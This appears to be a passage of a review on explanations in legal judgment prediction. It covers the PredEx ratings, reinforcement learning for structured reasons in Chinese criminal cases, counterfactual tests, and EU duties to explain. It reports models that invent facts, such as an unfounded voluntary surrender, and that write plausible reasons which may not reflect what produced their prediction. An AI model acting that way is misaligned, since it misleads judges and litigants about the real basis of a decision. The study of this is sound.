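In *Legal Judgment Reimagined*, Nigam, Sharma and colleagues (2024) created PredEx, a collection of 15,222 Indian cases in which law students marked the passages that explain the decision. They also asked language models to predict decisions and explain them. A co-author who was a senior legal expert rated the explanations from 1 to 5, where 3 meant partially accurate but missing critical details and 4 meant comparable to the expert explanation.

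| Model, PredEx cases | Accuracy of prediction | ROUGE-L with expert explanation | Expert rating (50 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 50.8% | 0.26 | 2.24 |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.3% | 0.21 | 3.06 |
| Llama-2-7B, further trained on PredEx | 52.2% | 0.44 | 2.84 |

Half of the test cases ended in acceptance, so all three models predicted about as well as a coin toss. Llama-2-7B's explanations still received a middling rating. An explanation can apparently describe much of a case correctly and still support the wrong result.

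The model whose wording was closest to the expert explanations also did not get the best rating. Further training doubled Llama-2-7B's ROUGE-L overlap score but slightly lowered its rating. Overlap scores, which much of the research on highlights relies on, can therefore rank explanations differently than a lawyer would.

In the paper's table of average ratings for 54 of the ILDC-expert judgments, the original Llama-2-7B scored 3.65 and the further-trained version 3.30. This conflicts with the paper's count of individual ratings, where the further-trained version did better.

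These models are now old. Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JPO*, trained newer ones to write structured reasons for Chinese criminal cases. Each answer has four steps: the key facts, the applicable articles of the criminal code, the charge and the sentence. A larger model first writes reasons for cases whose outcome it knows, and a smaller model learns to imitate them. Reinforcement learning then rewards the smaller model according to

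R = 0.75 × R_legal + 0.0625 × R_structure + 0.1875 × R_consistency

R_legal mainly measures whether the articles, charge and sentence match the court's. R_structure measures whether all four steps are present and long enough. R_consistency measures whether each step fits the one before it, for instance whether the sentence is typical for the charge in past cases.

Three legal experts read the reasons that three versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model wrote for 800 cases, and marked each step as satisfactory or not. They did not know which version had written the reasons.

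| Version | Facts | Articles | Charge | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before legal training | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| After imitation | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.70 |

The final version was clearly the best at every step, though the experts still rejected 30% of its reasoning about sentences. The experts largely agreed with each other (Fleiss' kappa of 0.73), whereas the two who marked ECtHR cases word by word had a Cohen's kappa of only 0.24. Lawyers may agree more easily on whether an argument is sound than on which words to highlight. Including a much weaker model probably also raised agreement, since its errors would have been easy to spot.

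A well-structured explanation can still contain invented facts. One sample output in the paper concerns a defendant who pushed a neighbour in a dispute over drainage pipes and broke the neighbour's leg. The output predicts ten months in prison, while the court imposed twelve. It gives the defendant's voluntary surrender as a reason for a lighter sentence, but the facts printed with the case include no surrender.

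### Do the written reasons lead to the prediction?

An expert's rating of written reasons measures plausibility, just as agreement with an expert rationale does. A language model could predict a charge from a few familiar words and then write a legal argument for it. Kang and colleagues saw a version of this problem in their training data. Because the larger model had the verdict, it tended to argue backwards from it unless the prompt made it work forward from the facts.

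They therefore tested the trained models on 500 cases in which legal collaborators had changed one fact that should alter the outcome, such as the grade of an injury, the quantity of drugs or the amount of money. The models' cited article, charge or sentence moved in the direction the law requires 43% of the time before legal training, 61% after imitation and 83% after reinforcement learning.

When the training prompt let the larger model argue backwards from the verdict, the final model's rate fell to 60%, while its score for predicting sentences fell only from 0.551 to 0.522. Two models can therefore predict sentences about equally well even though one responds to the decisive facts far less often.

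The 83% supports the conclusion that the model's answers usually depend on the decisive fact. Kang and colleagues go further and take it as evidence that the written reasoning drives the prediction, but a model could respond directly to a changed injury grade and still write reasons that play no part in its answer. To test the reasons, researchers could leave the facts alone, change "minor injury" to "serious injury" in the model's written analysis, and let the model continue. If the charge and sentence stayed the same, the written analysis would not have determined them.

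This test would be harder to apply to attention highlights, which contain no argument to alter. But researchers can change a decisive fact in the input to any model that predicts outcomes from text. They could make the same 500 edits for an attention-based classifier, then check whether its predictions change and whether its highlights include the edited fact. None of these studies put highlights and written reasons to the same test.

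### What European law requires

In *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025) examine three sources of a duty to explain when AI informs a court's decision.

| Source | What it requires | Main limit for courts |
|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | An explanation of how an automated decision came about | Covers only fully automated decisions |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | A meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision | Does not define how detailed or faithful the explanation must be |
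| European Convention on Human Rights, Article 6 | A reasoned judgment, and disclosure of relevant documents held by the court | No case law yet on AI used by judges |

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU confirmed that the GDPR contains "a genuine right to an explanation". The Court said the right's main purpose is to let people contest the decision. The right seldom helps in court, because current systems mostly assist judges rather than replace them.

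Article 86 of the AI Act covers systems that help judges research or interpret facts and law. Under the 2024 timetable, the article applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems in fields such as justice until December 2027 at the latest.

A highlighted passage could form part of an explanation under Article 86, but it would not be enough alone. It does not show how much weight the judge gave to the prediction, or how the passage and the law led to the decision. Metikoš and van Domselaar leave open whether an explanation must be faithful or may be a plausible approximation. An unfaithful highlight can harm a litigant who wants to contest the decision. They might spend the appeal disputing the highlighted account of an arrest when the prediction depended on the name of the lower court. Branting raises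 a similar concern that explanation methods such as LIME may violate due process if they mislead people about the real basis of a decision.

Article 6 of the Convention requires the court itself to give reasons. A heatmap of a model's attention weights does not give reasons, however closely it matches what a lawyer would mark. Reasons written by a language model look much more like a judgment, and a judge could adopt them. A higher court could then review them on their legal merits. But the litigant would still not know whether they describe what led the model to its prediction, or whether the judge would have reached the same decision without the model.
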